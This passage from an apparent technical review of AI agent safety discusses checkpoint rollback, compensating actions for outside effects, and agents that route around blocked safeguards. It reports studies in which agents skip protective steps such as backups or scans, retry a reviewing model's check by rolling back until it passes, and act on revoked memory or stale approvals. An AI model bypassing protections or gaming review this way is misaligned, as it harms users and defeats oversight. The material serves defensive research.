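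The Wu and Chang teams both mention using checkpoints to recover from an attack, but neither tested it. The latest checkpoint is usually the best one after a crash, but after an attack it may contain the planted text, and restoring it would bring that text back. The operator has to choose a checkpoint from before the agent read the Alder page, which requires a record of what the agent read and when, even if the restore takes only two milliseconds.

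### When a restored agent no longer matches its surroundings

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that restoring a checkpoint correctly can still be unsafe. In one example, an agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the result and records that it passed. Something then fails, and the user restores the files from before the clean-up. The agent still has the genuine record of the passed scan, so it releases the malicious version as verified.

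The team ran 347 tasks on each of five agent frameworks, restored a random checkpoint in each run and looked for such mismatches. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint had left out something that mattered to the task. This never happened with E2B, which saves files and memory together. The definition broadly covered anything that could change the task's outcome, but the researchers also picked 30 confirmed problems of various kinds and built a working attack on each.

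Tying the scan's result to a hash of the files would prevent the malware example, because the restored files wouldn't match it.

Rollback can also give an agent extra attempts at a check. A reviewing model may reject a branch once and accept it the next time, so an agent that can restore the state before the review can keep trying. Wu, Chang and colleagues suggest offering rollback to agents as a tool, and estimate from one recorded run that it would have cut the time from 434 to 307 seconds. This is useful for an honest agent, but for a sub-agent that reads the open web, the orchestrator should control rollback and keep its count of rejected attempts where a restore can't reset it.

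### What no rollback reaches

Restoring every file and program in the workspace does not undo changes made outside it. The operator can only offset those changes with a new action, called a *compensating action*.

| Effect | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An email giving the false lead figure | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient did in the meantime |
| An order for Alder filters | Cancel or return it | Fees, delays and any filters already in use |
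| A leaked password | Replace it | Anything somebody took before the change |
| Competitors' confidential quotes sent to Alder | None | Alder knows the prices |
| A memory another agent has formed | Delete it and restart the agent | Copies and summaries in other places |

Marking a memory record as revoked is not enough if the software goes on retrieving it, even though memory looks like the easiest of these to fix because it is inside the operator's own systems. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents that shared a memory store after one of its records had been revoked. Under default settings, the agent carrying out the task still took the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs. A reviewing agent gave little protection because it received the revoked record too. It agreed with 82% of the first agent's unsafe decisions even when that agent kept no journal of its work.

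The best way to handle messages and payments is to delay them. A sub-agent can write an email or an order to an outbox on its branch, and software outside the branch sends it after the merge. If the gate rejects the branch, nothing in the outbox is sent. This doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue, such as an answer from a supplier. It also doesn't prevent leaks through reading, because a web search can carry a secret in its query. If a bad branch does merge, its emails are sent too, so a costly order may deserve a further delay or a separate approval.

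When the software does act, it has to record the action, and a crash can come between the two. Wu, Li and colleagues tested acting first and recording first on 96 simulated workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the software acted first, for instance by paying twice, and in 93 when it recorded first, because the restored agent skipped an action that had never happened. Changing the order therefore isn't a solution, though the figures don't show how often such crashes occur, because the failures were deliberate.

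The usual solution is to give each action a unique number that the outside service also stores. If the restored agent sends payment 42 again, the service finds that number already stored and doesn't pay twice. This works only if the service supports it, and Dong and colleagues likewise conclude that a sandbox alone can't undo changes to remote systems.

The operator also needs a permanent record of outside effects that survives when a branch is discarded or restored. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again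 or pay the second supplier as well.

Their solution keeps the record where the agent can't change it and checks every restore or merge against it. A repeated request for approval reuses the first approval, and the software refuses a merge that would lead to a second payment. They prove that a list of calls and approvals isn't enough, because a restored call to "approve purchase 42" can look identical to a request for a new purchase. The record must also show which calls refer to the same action. The proofs cover the rules and assume that every outside action passes through the software.

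APPA keeps such a log and shares it across all of an agent's branches, but Kravchenko and colleagues count an action as done only when the tool reports success. If a payment went through but its confirmation was lost, it would look as if the payment had never happened. A safer log would also record each attempt before it starts, and the software would check with the payment service about any attempt without a result.

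### When a blocked agent finds another way

Cleaning up means blocking a source, a tool, a credential or a rejected branch. Agents that meet an obstacle usually look for another way to finish, which may lack the original safeguards. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with seven models on tasks that required a protective step, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a report before uploading it. The researchers planted no instructions and only made some of the services fail.

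When failures were aimed at the protective step, agents continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When failures were random, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs, partly because random failures hit the protective step less often. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a check of the final result would have found nothing wrong.

Even when everything worked, agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs. The models were well behind the best available in November, and they varied widely. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in its 36 runs with targeted failures, but clear information didn't reliably help the weaker models. In a follow-up experiment, agents planned to go ahead in 68 runs after receiving a genuine signed report that the protection was not in place.

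Replacement work must pass the same gate as the original, even when the repair is urgent. In the filter example, the operator might discard the researcher's branch and tell a new researcher to use the certifier's register. If the register is offline, the new researcher may take the figure from a shop's website, which may have copied it from Alder.

Ma and colleagues also tested software that checks for the protection when an agent acts, whichever route the agent took. Agents lost protection 97 times without the software and never with it. This is largely by design, since the software refuses any unprotected action it recognizes. Its effect on task completion is more informative. During failures, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks when the software only refused actions, and 21 of 33 when it also identified acceptable alternatives. A merge gate that rejects a branch should likewise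 specify the evidence required, such as a figure from the register.

A last set of scripted tests covered permissions that changed between planning and acting. In 112 cases, the plan relied on an approval that was no longer valid. The version that checked again at the moment of action rejected all 112, while the version that used the earlier approval rejected none. Without that second check, a plan can still go ahead after an operator withdraws its permission during a clean-up.
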